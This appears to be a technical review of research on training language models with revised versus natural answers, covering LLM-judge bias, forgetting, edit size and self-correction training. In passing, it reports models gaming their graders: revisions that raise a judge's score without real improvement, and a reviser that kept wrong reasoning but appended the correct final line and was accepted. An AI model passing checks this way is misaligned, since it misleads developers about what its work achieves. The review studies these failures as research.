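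A judge can also favour a student that learned from its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B each answer 30,000 general prompts, then fine-tuned a separate student on each model's answers. The three teachers then judged the students in pairs. The researchers measured bias by comparing the win rate a judge gave its own student with the average rate that student received from the two teachers. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B as the student, the win rate a judge gave its own student was 23.6% above that average. Between GPT-4o and Llama, the bias was close to zero.

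The bias was smaller when the judge was less closely related to the teacher:

| Relation between teacher and judge | Average bias |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students, but rewriting the answers to remove their style or formatting cut the bias between GPT and Gemini roughly in half. SFT passed on more of the bias than DPO did (23.6% against 5.2%). Programming questions were among those with more bias, and mathematics questions had the least. Li and colleagues didn't run any code, so they measured the judges' preferences and not how many faulty programs the judges would accept.

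In a loop, this bias can raise $r(y)$ for answers that resemble the teacher's. If the same model writes the first round's answers and judges the second round's, the acceptance rate may rise because the student has picked up the judge's style, even if its code has not improved.

### Newer answers and newer judges

A judge that was accurate in the first round can become less accurate as the answers improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model. On olympiad-style mathematics, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the newer models' answers.

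Judges trained on the newer models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on them, so some of the shortfall came from outdated training, even if those answers were also harder to judge. The updated judges remained nearly as good on the older answers, and were sometimes better. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, in one case by 10.2 points. Singh and colleagues tested mathematics and multiple-choice questions, not code, and trained the judges specially for the task. A general model prompted to act as a judge may be affected differently as the models it judges change.

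Replacing the judge changes the standard all at once. In the replication of Jin and Chen's code-review study, the newer models rejected far fewer of the programs labelled correct than the older ones did. A developer who made a similar change between rounds would see many more answers accepted, even if the answering model hadn't improved.

Another risk is that the judge and the model can drift together if the judge is retrained on the loop's own output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a related case, in which people's preferences shift in response to the model that their choices help train. It identifies drifting preferences and loss of diversity as the main risks, and finds that adding real data makes the process more stable. Its experiments used images and short news texts.

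A developer can detect a change in the judge's standard by running every new judge on a fixed set of programs with carefully checked labels. Since the programs stay the same, any consistent change in the acceptance rate comes from the judge or its prompt. A fixed set can't show whether the judge grades newer answers less accurately, so the developer also needs to check a fresh sample from each round by running the code. If false passes become more common in the fresh samples but not in the fixed set, the answers have changed in ways the judge can't grade reliably.

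## Is it better to train on revised answers or on natural ones?

If a model can write a correct answer itself, developers have little reason to train it on a revised one. The choice is harder for prompts the model always fails. In mathematics, training a model on lightly corrected versions of its own failed attempts taught it to solve many such problems with little harm to its other results, while heavier rewrites worked less well. There is much less evidence for code.

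### The case for revised answers

Revising answers keeps hard prompts in the training data that a strict filter would remove, although sampling more answers per prompt or lowering the filter's threshold also keeps some of them. Researchers have measured the loss of hard prompts but haven't tested whether revision is the best way to prevent it.

Revision can also supply a correct answer where sampling finds none. If a model fails a problem 100 times, there is no correct attempt to select, but a reviser that sees the failed tests may be able to correct one of the attempts. Researchers have tested this argument, mainly in mathematics, and it held up fairly well against the objections that such problems are too hard to be worth training on and that a stronger teacher could write the answers from scratch.

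A model sometimes makes the same mistake in every answer it writes to a problem. Suppose it writes eight programs to find the longest word in a list, and all eight crash when the list is empty. Selection can only pick one of the eight, while a reviser can add the missing check. But mentioning empty lists in the prompt that generates the answers might work just as well, and revision can also break working code, as it did in JETTS. Experiments have shown that revision can repair programs, but not that a student trained on the repaired programs stops making the same mistake in new ones.

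### The case against them

A revised answer may be very different from anything the model would write, so training on it can have the usual drawbacks of off-policy data. A light edit avoids much of this problem because it keeps most of the model's own text. Researchers have tested the effect of edit size directly, but only in mathematics.

Training on unfamiliar text can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Defenders of revision can reply that natural answers sometimes cause forgetting too. Experiments outside coding support both claims.

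Revision may pass on more of the judge's preferences than selection does. If a judge scores heavily commented code higher, the reviser can keep adding comments until the answer passes, whereas selection can only favour comments that the model already writes. Developers can reduce the problem by instructing the judge to ignore style, or by using tests instead to decide which answers pass. This argument has been only partly tested. Pan and colleagues showed with college essays that revision can raise a judge's scores without improving the text for human readers, but they didn't train a model on the results.

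Training on revised answers might also teach a model to sound surer than it should. The student learns to give, in one step and without hesitation, an answer that took three attempts and outside feedback. On a similar new problem, it might sound just as sure but get the code wrong. However, the student may acquire the ability to solve such problems in one step, and a natural answer that was the only success in 20 attempts sounds just as sure as a revised one. The main experiments on revised answers didn't measure confidence, so this worry is plausible but lacks direct evidence.

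Finally, revision can hide a model's failures from its developers. Someone who reads the finished dataset sees a correct answer to every hard prompt and no sign that the model got most of them wrong at first. The experiments don't address this either, but developers can easily fix it by having the pipeline save each first attempt and the reason it was rejected.

### Measuring how far an answer is from the model

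Researchers usually measure the distance between an answer and the model they are training by the answer's log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. SFT raises this number. If the log-likelihood starts out very low, training has to change the model more to make the answer likely.

In the sorting example, suppose the model's failed attempt is `return sorted(words)`. A light edit gives `return sorted(words, key=len)`. A full rewrite might give:

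```
result = list(words)
result.sort(key=len)
return result
```

Both corrections work. The table uses invented probabilities for each token and ignores line breaks:

| Answer | Probability of each token | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | `return` 0.9, `sorted` 0.8, `(` 1, `words` 1, `)` 0.98 | −0.3 |
| Light edit | `return` 0.9, `sorted` 0.8, `(` 1, `words` 1, `,` 0.01, `key` 0.9, `=` 1, `len` 0.5, `)` 1 | −5.7 |
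| Full rewrite | `result` 0.02, `=` 1, `list` 0.2, `(` 1, `words` 1, `)` 1, `result` 0.3, `.` 0.9, `sort` 0.5, `(` 1, `key` 0.1, `=` 1, `len` 0.5, `)` 1, `return` 0.9, `result` 1 | −10.6 |

The model would write the light edit about three times in 1,000 and the rewrite about twice in 100,000. The light edit is unlikely mostly because of one token, the comma, where the model would normally have closed the bracket. The rewrite contains several unlikely choices.

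Each additional token can only lower the total, so a short answer may look close to the model just because it is short. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this advantage, but it can make a light edit and a rewrite look equally close. In the example, their averages are −0.64 and −0.66, respectively. The total is more informative when the answers have similar lengths.

Revisers don't reliably make light edits to code unless the prompt asks for them. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in 400 Python functions and had models fix them. One bug needed a one-line fix, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Across 50 combinations of models and settings, asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible cut unnecessary changes by about a third on average and raised the share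 of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points.

A reviser can also leave correct programs alone. In its coding experiments, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) includes each program's test score in the reviser's prompt, along with an instruction to return a fully correct program unchanged.

### Forgetting and on-policy data

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared how much models forget under SFT and under RL. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions, general knowledge or the Countdown number puzzle. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. For SFT, they used correct answers from Llama 3.3-70B. In RL, the model learned from answers that it wrote itself during training. The table shows changes in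 percentage points, and a negative loss means that the model improved on the other tasks:

| Model and training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain on task | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
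| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

RL differs from SFT in other ways too, so Chen and colleagues tested those separately. Removing the term that keeps the model close to its starting point made little difference in most cases. A simpler RL algorithm learned less but also forgot little. They concluded that on-policy data was the main reason for the difference.

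Their explanation uses KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $\pi^*$ is the ideal model and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is large when the model gives a low probability to target answers. RL minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is large when the model writes answers that the ideal model wouldn't. In a simulation, the researchers represented old knowledge and the new task as two peaks in a curve. By the time SFT had learned the new peak, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.12, while RL left the old peak largely intact. When the simulated model could form only one peak, SFT forgot slightly less than RL (0.64 against 0.70). The researchers consider the two-peak version more realistic, but both versions are much simpler than a language model.

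Training on natural answers didn't prevent forgetting by itself. The researchers also ran SFT on correct answers that the starting model had written. This caused much more forgetting than RL for a similar gain on the task. A stored answer is on-policy for the model that wrote it, but becomes less so as training changes the model. When the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, two Qwen models matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting.

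The experiments suggest that a developer who wants to keep a model from forgetting should consider when the pipeline generated an answer as well as whether it was revised. However, they did not include coding tasks or revised answers.

### Having the model retell a correct solution

Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, prove a result that helps show when revision is worthwhile. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of correct answers to a prompt. Among all distributions that produce only correct answers, the one closest to the model, as measured by KL divergence, is

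$$p_{\mathcal{C}}(y) = \frac{p(y)\,\mathbf{1}(y \in \mathcal{C})}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,\mathbf{1}(y' \in \mathcal{C})}.$$

Rejection sampling with a perfect grader produces the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. If a model solves a problem reasonably often, its natural correct answers are therefore already as close to its own distribution as correct answers can be. Revision becomes useful when correct answers are too rare to sample.

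Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, follow a rule that fits this result. They start with mathematics problems that have expert solutions and choose each training answer in three steps:

1. The model tries the problem ten times. If any answer is correct, the pipeline keeps one of the correct answers at random.
2. If all ten fail, the model reads the expert's solution and solves the problem again in its own words, also ten times. The pipeline keeps one correct answer if there is one.
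3. If those fail too, the pipeline uses the expert's text.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the three steps produced the following data:

| Answer used for training | Problems | Average log-likelihood of the expert's text | Average log-likelihood of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own correct answer | 28,752 | −184 | −83 |
| Retold solution | 11,620 | −281 | −259 |
| Expert's text | 7,634 | −296 | None |

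Retelling the harder solutions brought them only slightly closer to the model's own writing. The retold solutions improved the log-likelihood by 21, compared with 101 for the model's own answers to easier problems. Differences in length may account for part of either change.

The mixed dataset still produced better models. SFT on it raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 21.7% to 30.3%, compared with 23.2% after SFT on the expert solutions. For Llama 3.1-8B, SFT on the expert solutions lowered accuracy from 15.4% to 11.4%, while the mixed dataset raised it to 19.1%.

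A further experiment tested natural and retold answers separately and together, using a variant of SFT that gives less weight to tokens the model considers unlikely. Replacing expert solutions with the model's own correct answers raised the score from a baseline of 36.6% to 38.8%. Replacing them with retold solutions raised it to 38.4%, and doing both raised it to 42.0%. The retold solutions gave nearly the same gain as the model's own answers with fewer than half as many problems, but those problems were harder, so this isn't a fair test of which kind of answer is better.

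### Training a model to rewrite

One weakness of retelling is that the model has the expert's solution in its prompt. The text it writes may be likely given that prompt but unlikely given only the question, which is the prompt used in training. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using RL to train a rewriting agent, a version of the model that specialises in rewriting solutions.

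The agent earns no reward unless its rewrite passes two checks. A program checks the final answer, and then a judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, checks the reasoning. Rewrites that pass earn more if the original model, given only the question, considers them likely. The agent also earns a reward for variety among its rewrites. After training the agent on 50,000 problems, the researchers had it rewrite solutions to another 50,000 and used these for SFT. The table gives average scores on mathematics and general benchmarks:

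| Training data | Llama 3.2-3B, mathematics | Llama 3.2-3B, general | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Mistral-7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.9 | 45.2 | 10.6 | 40.5 |
| Expert solutions | 21.8 | 37.3 | 15.4 | 32.8 |
| *Mind the Gap* method | 20.3 | 40.4 | 14.6 | 34.4 |
| Rewriting agent | 21.1 | 43.2 | 16.5 | 37.6 |

Compared with the expert solutions, the agent's rewrites gave Llama nearly the same gain in mathematics and Mistral a larger one, with much less forgetting. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model showed similar results to the larger one. When the researchers removed the reward for likely text, the general score of Llama 3.2-3B fell from 43.2 to 39.4. This is fairly direct evidence that forgetting depends on how far the answers are from what the model would write itself.

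The agent, which rewrites every solution, also did better than the *Mind the Gap* method, which keeps natural answers wherever the model can solve the problem. Revised answers can therefore be at least as useful as natural ones in a mixed dataset. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting, because the agent also had extra training and a reward for variety. The judge might also have favoured a certain style of reasoning, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody had checked its verdicts against human ones.

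Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RAFT*, give judges a larger role. The original model rewrites each reference answer, and a filter drops rewrites whose meaning has changed too much. Another model then combines the rewrite with the reference answer several times, and a group of judges picks the best version. During training, the original model also guides the student on answers that the student writes itself. The researchers tested this on about 2,000 question-and-answer pairs in each of five subjects, such as law and science:

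| Model | Subject questions, SFT | Subject questions, RAFT | General questions, original model | General questions, SFT | General questions, RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 12.8% | 17.2% | 68.0% | 61.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 15.1% | 16.5% | 46.0% | 36.8% | 40.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.1% | 21.6% | 52.5% | 31.5% | 43.2% |

Most of the gain in subject accuracy seems to come from the added guidance, not the revised answers. Li and colleagues ran ordinary SFT on the revised answers with SmolLM3-3B in three subjects. Accuracy was 0.9 to 1.7 points higher than with the reference answers, and the guidance added another 3.3 to 4.9 points. Judging from the reported percentages, the test sets seem to have had only about 60 to 120 questions. If so, each gain from the revised answers amounts to one more correct reply. The evidence on forgetting is a little stronger, because scores on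 general questions rose by 2 to 3.5 points in all three subjects. The researchers didn't test code generation.

### Correcting failed attempts on problems the model never solves

*Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the main question. The researchers took problems that a model had failed in all 16 attempts, had a stronger model (usually Claude Opus 4.8) correct some of the failed attempts, and trained the original model on the corrections. They gave the stronger model the problem, the failed attempt and the correct final answer, and told it to change only what was needed. A grader then checked the result.

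In one example, people throw 225 cents into a pond and one of them takes a quarter back out. The student answered 225. The correction kept the whole calculation and added a line that subtracts 25.

Training made the tokens that the correction added more likely and the tokens it removed less likely. It also included SFT on any correct answers that the student wrote by itself. After each update, the student tried a new batch of problems, and the stronger model corrected the student's latest mistakes.

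#### Results by size of edit

To find out whether light edits matter, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on corrections of different sizes. They used 122 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and repeated each experiment three times. They also tried the dataset's own reference solutions, which keep nothing of the student's attempt. The shift is the log-likelihood of the correction minus that of the failed attempt:

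| Training target | Tokens added or removed | Shift in log-likelihood | Score on the 122 hard problems | Score on other GSM8K problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | None | None | 0% | About 95.5% |
| Light edit | 276 | −86 | 56.0% | 91.6% |
| Larger rewrite | 879 | −372 | 30.1% | 84.7% |
| Largest rewrite | 1,061 | −433 | 25.4% | 80.7% |
| Reference solution | 926 | +3,969 | 48.9% | 74.4% |

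The model learned to solve about twice as many of the hard problems from light edits as from larger rewrites, a difference too large to be chance. The fall from 91.6% to 80.7% on other problems is less certain because results for the larger rewrites varied a lot between runs. With the reference solutions, the loss on other problems is clear, but scores on the hard problems varied too much to distinguish from those for light edits. Replacing an answer entirely may therefore teach hard problems nearly as well as lightly editing it, but with a larger loss on other problems.

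Length can distort this measure. The reference solutions are much shorter than the student's attempts, so their total log-likelihood is higher even though their wording is unlike the student's. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore don't compare the shift for the reference solutions with the other shifts.

They also derive a limit on how far the model can fall short of the best possible performance. For at least one of its $M$ rounds of training,

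$$\text{shortfall} \le H\,\Delta_{\max}(\tilde{\varepsilon}+\tilde{\gamma}_M) + \eta\, m\, H.$$

Here $H$ is the maximum answer length, $\Delta_{\max}$ is the most harm one bad token can do, and $\tilde{\varepsilon}+\tilde{\gamma}_M$ reflects the model's error in learning the corrections. In the last term, $m$ is the average edit size and $\eta$ is the effect of one edited token on later ones. If the edit size stays small as answers get longer, the limit grows in proportion to $H$. If the correction replaces the whole answer, $m$ grows with $H$ and the limit grows with $H^2$. Smaller edits reduce the last term, but more training doesn't. The proof assumes that each edited token has a limited effect on what follows, which the researchers acknowledge may be a strong assumption.

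The lower scores may partly come from penalising good text. The training method makes all removed tokens less likely, including those that weren't wrong, and larger rewrites remove more of the student's text. Ordinary SFT on a revised answer wouldn't penalise that text. The hard problems in the table were also used in training, so those scores could include memorised answers.

Another experiment suggests that the model learned more than individual answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 501 hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on 127 others that it had also failed 16 times. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 1.3% to 5.6%, and the share of test problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 15.0% to 35.4%. The true gains may be smaller, because the researchers trained the model only once and reported the checkpoint that scored best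 on the test problems.

#### Natural answers to the same problems

In one version of the GSM8K experiments, the student trained only on its own correct answers. It had failed all the problems it trained on at first, but occasionally solved one during training. With these natural answers alone, it reached 9.6% on the hard problems and 94.4% on the others. SFT on both natural answers and corrections gave 48.4% and 87.7%, and the full method gave 60.1% and 93.8%.

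The model learned little from natural answers because only about 6% of its attempts were correct, which left few to train on. This result therefore doesn't show that natural answers are worse targets than corrections, but it does support the argument that revision can supply training data when sampling produces almost none. The results for SFT also varied considerably between runs, so its apparent harm to performance on other problems is uncertain.

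#### Who makes the correction, and when

The quality of the reviser mattered a great deal. The student reached 56.0% on the hard problems when Claude lightly edited its attempts, but only 21.9% when a copy of the original Qwen3-8B corrected them with the right answer in its prompt. The smaller model tended to add a new solution at the end instead of repairing the old one. Unless the prompt told it to derive the answer, it also left wrong reasoning unchanged and added the correct final line, and the grader accepted the result. A developer who has a model revise its own code could have the same problem if the judge checks only part of the answer.

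Corrections also became less useful as the student changed. Across all models and subjects, students trained on newly made corrections solved 37% of the hard problems, compared with about 20% for those trained on corrections of the original model's attempts. Reusing the old corrections reduced performance on other problems to 60% of its original level.

Stored corrections worked much better when the dataset was larger and training passed over it only twice. The researchers used Qwen2.5-3B and 7,962 MATH problems to compare their corrections with the method of Karan and colleagues, which repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer with a reference solution in view and keeps changes that make the text more likely under the student. SFT on those rewrites gave an average mathematics score of 53.4%, compared with 24.1% for SFT on the original solutions. SFT on a mixture of the student's own correct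 answers and light corrections by Claude scored 54.5%, with about one-thirtieth of the computing on the student's hardware. With the full training method, stored corrections scored 55.7% and new ones 52.7%, although the new ones covered far fewer examples. A developer who makes one or two passes over a large set of revised answers may therefore not need to keep replacing them.

### What is known about code

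Deshmukh and colleagues included one coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench. For code, the stronger model saw which tests the student's program had failed and returned a corrected program. The researchers compared their method with two earlier ones that make corrections without updating them as the student changes. SPOT asks for light edits, while SODA doesn't emphasise keeping edits small. Qwen3-8B trained on 100 problems it had always failed, with these results:

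| Method | Problems used in training | 50 other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | About 0% | 37.1% |
| SPOT | 21.7% | 41.3% |
| SODA | 23.7% | 31.3% |
| Projected distillation, corrections by Claude | 30.8% | 35.3% |
| Projected distillation, corrections by Qwen3-32B | 32.5% | 38.7% |

Corrected programs taught the model to solve some problems it had never solved before, with no clear loss on other problems except perhaps with SODA. SPOT did better than SODA on the other problems, which fits the finding about light edits, but the two methods also train the model differently. Each of the 50 problems counts for two percentage points, so most of the differences in the last column are too small to interpret. None of the methods produced noticeable learning on code with OLMo-2-7B. The researchers varied the size of edits only in mathematics, where changing one line seldom requires changes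 elsewhere, but a program with the wrong algorithm may need a full rewrite before it works.

None of these studies compares revised and natural answers to the same hard coding prompts, and perhaps nobody has published such a comparison. It would need prompts that the model solves occasionally, since a prompt it never solves has no natural correct answer. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, 59 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. For each prompt, researchers could collect a natural correct answer, a light correction of a failed attempt and a heavy rewrite of the same attempt. They would check all three with tests that the reviser hadn't seen.

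They would then run the same SFT on each set several times and test the models on new hard problems, ordinary coding tasks and unrelated abilities. The sets would have the same prompts and number of examples, and only correct programs, so differences in the results would have to come from the answers. Recording each answer's length and log-likelihood before training would help show whether those differences are explained by how far the answers are from what the model would write.

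Prompts that the model never solves need a separate experiment, because the alternative to revising its answers is to leave those prompts out. One dataset would include revised answers to these prompts, and another would replace them with extra natural answers to prompts the model can solve. Training on two versions of the first dataset, one with revisions that a judge approved and one with revisions that passed hidden tests, would show how much harm the judge's mistakes cause. Asking each trained model to rate its confidence in its answers to new problems would also test whether revised answers make it overconfident.

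## Should the training example show the mistake as well as the correction?

After a pipeline revises an answer, it has the failed attempt, the feedback and the correction, and a training example can include all three. Showing the mistake is most useful for models that will get feedback when people use them, and it works better if the model isn't also trained to write the mistake. SFT on such examples has had mixed results in teaching models to find mistakes that nobody points out.

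### Three forms of one example

Take the function that should sort words by length. The model first writes `return sorted(words)`, a test reports that "apple" came before "fig", and the model changes the line to `return sorted(words, key=len)`. A developer can turn this into a training example in three ways:

| Part of the example | Correction alone | Full dialogue | Masked dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
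| Request | Model reads it | Model reads it | Model reads it |
| `return sorted(words)` | Left out | Model learns to write it | Model reads it |
| Test report | Left out | Model reads it | Model reads it |
| `return sorted(words, key=len)` | Model learns to write it | Model learns to write it | Model learns to write it |

The masked dialogue leaves the failed attempt in the model's input but removes it from the training loss:

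$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for tokens in the failed attempt or the test report and 1 for tokens in the correction.

A model trained on the correction alone learns to write the working line straight after the request, but gets no practice in using a test report. Training on the full dialogue, which Llama 3's execution loop stored, teaches the model to repair the line after the report, but also to write the alphabetical version in response to the original request. Training on the masked dialogue teaches only the repair, so the model's first attempt improves only if what it learns from the repair carries over.

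Say a model's first attempt is right with probability $p$, and it repairs a share $r$ of its failures after feedback. It then succeeds with probability $p+(1-p)r$ when it gets feedback and $p$ when it doesn't. Suppose training on full dialogues lowers $p$ from 40% to 30% and raises $r$ from 50% to 60%. Success with feedback rises from 70% to 72%, but success without it falls from 40% to 30%.

The share of tasks a model solves at first and the share of its failures it repairs can move in opposite directions. In *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) tested several trained versions of one model on 26 C++ tasks, four times each. One version solved 36.5% of the tasks at first and repaired 15.2% of its failures, while another solved 23.1% and repaired 21.2%. The versions had different prompts, and the repair rates come from only 66 and 80 failures, so the difference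 in repair could be chance.

### When no feedback arrives

Without a test report, the model has to find the mistake itself. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models can do this by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own output. Across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, the success rate averaged 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own output. The tasks were mostly mathematics. The result overstates how many real mistakes a model could fix if it noticed them. When Tsui presented models' real errors as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

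Tsui reduced this weakness in Llama 3.1-8B through SFT on 5,306 reasoning examples, many of which contained a mistake and its correction in the same answer. The gap between the two conditions shrank by 76%. On grade-school mathematics problems, the model recovered from 36% of the errors planted in its own output, up from less than 3%. But adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no training, reduced the gap by 89% on average across the models, so they could already fix many of these errors when prompted to look again.

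*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) builds that prompt into the answer. The model learns to write an answer, a critique and, if necessary, a revision in one pass. Training masks wrong first answers. When the first answer is right, the example ends after the critique, so the model practises deciding whether to revise, though its decision depends on how good its critique is.

### Why SFT on corrections failed in 2024

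Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition mathematics problems twice. Before the second attempt, they told the model that there might be an error in its first answer, but not whether there was one. They built one SFT dataset from dialogues in which the model corrected a wrong answer, and another by pairing wrong answers with correct ones.

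The original model's accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because it changed many correct answers to wrong ones. After SFT on the successful dialogues, accuracy still fell, from 55.4% to 41.2%. After SFT on the pairs, it rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, mostly because the model left more correct answers alone. When the pairs were supplemented with examples in which both answers were correct, accuracy was the same on both attempts.

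Kumar and colleagues identified two causes. The training data contained the original model's mistakes, but the trained model made different ones. As training went on, it got better at correcting the stored attempts but worse at correcting its own. The model could also do well on the training problems by giving its best answer first and then changing little or nothing, which they call behavior collapse. Ordinary RL on two attempts fixed the mismatch in mistakes but not the behavior collapse.

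Their method, SCoRe, uses RL in two stages. The first rewards correct second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, so that there are still mistakes to fix. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

$$\alpha\,(r_2-r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Fixing a wrong answer earns an extra $\alpha$, and spoiling a correct one costs $\alpha$.

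For code, the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval. They also tested how well it repaired wrong programs that another model, PaLM 2, had written:

| Method | Repairs of PaLM 2's programs | HumanEval, first attempt | HumanEval, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| SFT on pairs | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% |

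After SFT, the model repaired PaLM 2's programs almost as well as it did after SCoRe, but it made its own programs slightly worse when it revised them. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the SCoRe model's second attempt fixed about 25 wrong answers and broke about five correct ones. A developer who tests a repair model only on stored failures could therefore miss how well it revises its own programs, which is what matters in use. But these models are old, and Tsui found that newer reasoning models have little or no trouble correcting planted errors in their own output.

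### A pilot with verified corrections

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) tested SFT on corrections again under favourable conditions. It used mathematics questions that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B answered correctly some of the time. GPT-5.6-Sol marked an error in each wrong attempt and wrote a hint. A copy of the Qwen model then continued from the error, with the hint and a worked solution in its prompt. Qiu and Agarwal kept the corrections that reached the right answer and made sense without the solution.

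This left 125 questions for the smaller model and 102 for the larger one, of which the researchers held out 25 and 20 for testing. Training used the masked form without the hint, so the model saw the flawed attempt but learned only from the correction. The table compares the original models with versions trained entirely on corrections:

| Measure | 4B, original | 4B, trained | 8B, original | 8B, trained |
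|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token on new corrections | 0.414 | 0.361 | 0.418 | 0.385 |
| Correct after continuing from an error | 91.5% | 87.7% | 86.3% | 86.9% |
| Correct after continuing with a hint | 96.5% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| Average on five competition benchmarks | 60.4% | 53.2% | 62.5% | 60.1% |

The lower loss shows that the models learned to predict corrections, but they didn't reliably get better at recovering from errors. The original models already recovered about 90% of the time, and each test question counts for four or five percentage points, so the pilot could easily have missed a modest benefit.

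The fall in competition benchmark scores is better evidence of harm, at least for the smaller model. A further test traced it to the corrections themselves. The pipeline had kept the shortest suitable correction for each question, which may have taught the models to reason too briefly. When corrections made up only a quarter of the training, the smaller model lost 1.5 points and the larger one almost nothing.

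### Teachers that continue from a flawed start

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt and is trained to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token, given what the student has written so far. If the student starts its sorting function with a comment about putting the words in alphabetical order, even a strong teacher may give a high probability to `return sorted(words)` as the next line, and training then makes the mistake more likely.

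*Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for this problem in competition mathematics. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 904 problems that it solved at most 75% of the time, usually with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. The student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's, but its accuracy didn't improve. The researchers report a decline in all eight configurations they counted. If improvement and decline were equally likely, that would happen less than 1% of the time.

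This is weaker evidence against flawed starts than it seems. The eight configurations include one that used RL without a teacher and one that trained on guidance from reference solutions. The main test had only 30 problems, and the untrained student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7% when the researchers repeated the test. The same software raised a smaller model's score on grade-school problems from 43.6% to 48.2%, but the student, the teacher and the difficulty of the problems all differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of flawed starts.

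In *SCOPE*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured more directly whether a teacher can recover from a student's mistakes. They collected a 1.5-billion-parameter student's wrong attempts at 2,000 mathematics problems, cut them off at different points, and had a 7-billion-parameter teacher finish them. The more of the attempt they kept, the less often the teacher reached the right answer. When they kept 80%, the teacher recovered at best about 35% of the time.

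The teacher did better on attempts that were more predictable to it, by up to 19.4 points. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave those attempts more weight in distillation, and they did the same for correct answers to which the student assigned low probability. Together, these changes raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 52.3% with ordinary distillation to 55.2%. Ordinary distillation had already raised the student's score from 47.9%, so the method can still help despite flawed starts when the training data also contains many correct attempts.

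A coding pipeline can reduce the problem by showing the teacher the whole failed program and the test report, then asking for a new program. The old program can still distract the teacher. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that code models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters succeeded less often when they were given their own failed program than when they tried again without it. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the difference was not statistically significant. The smaller models tended to make local changes to a program that needed a different approach.

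### What small repairs teach

Zhu and colleagues, who measured how much models rewrite when they fix bugs, also tested whether training could make the repairs smaller. Zhu and colleagues planted between one and ten bugs in each of 4,141 programs and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to fix them in four ways:

- SFT used the smallest possible repair, which restored the original code.
- Rejection sampling drew eight repairs from the model and used the three smallest that passed the tests.
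- DPO taught the model to prefer the smallest passing repair to the largest.
- RL rewarded repairs that passed the tests, with a penalty for unnecessary changes.

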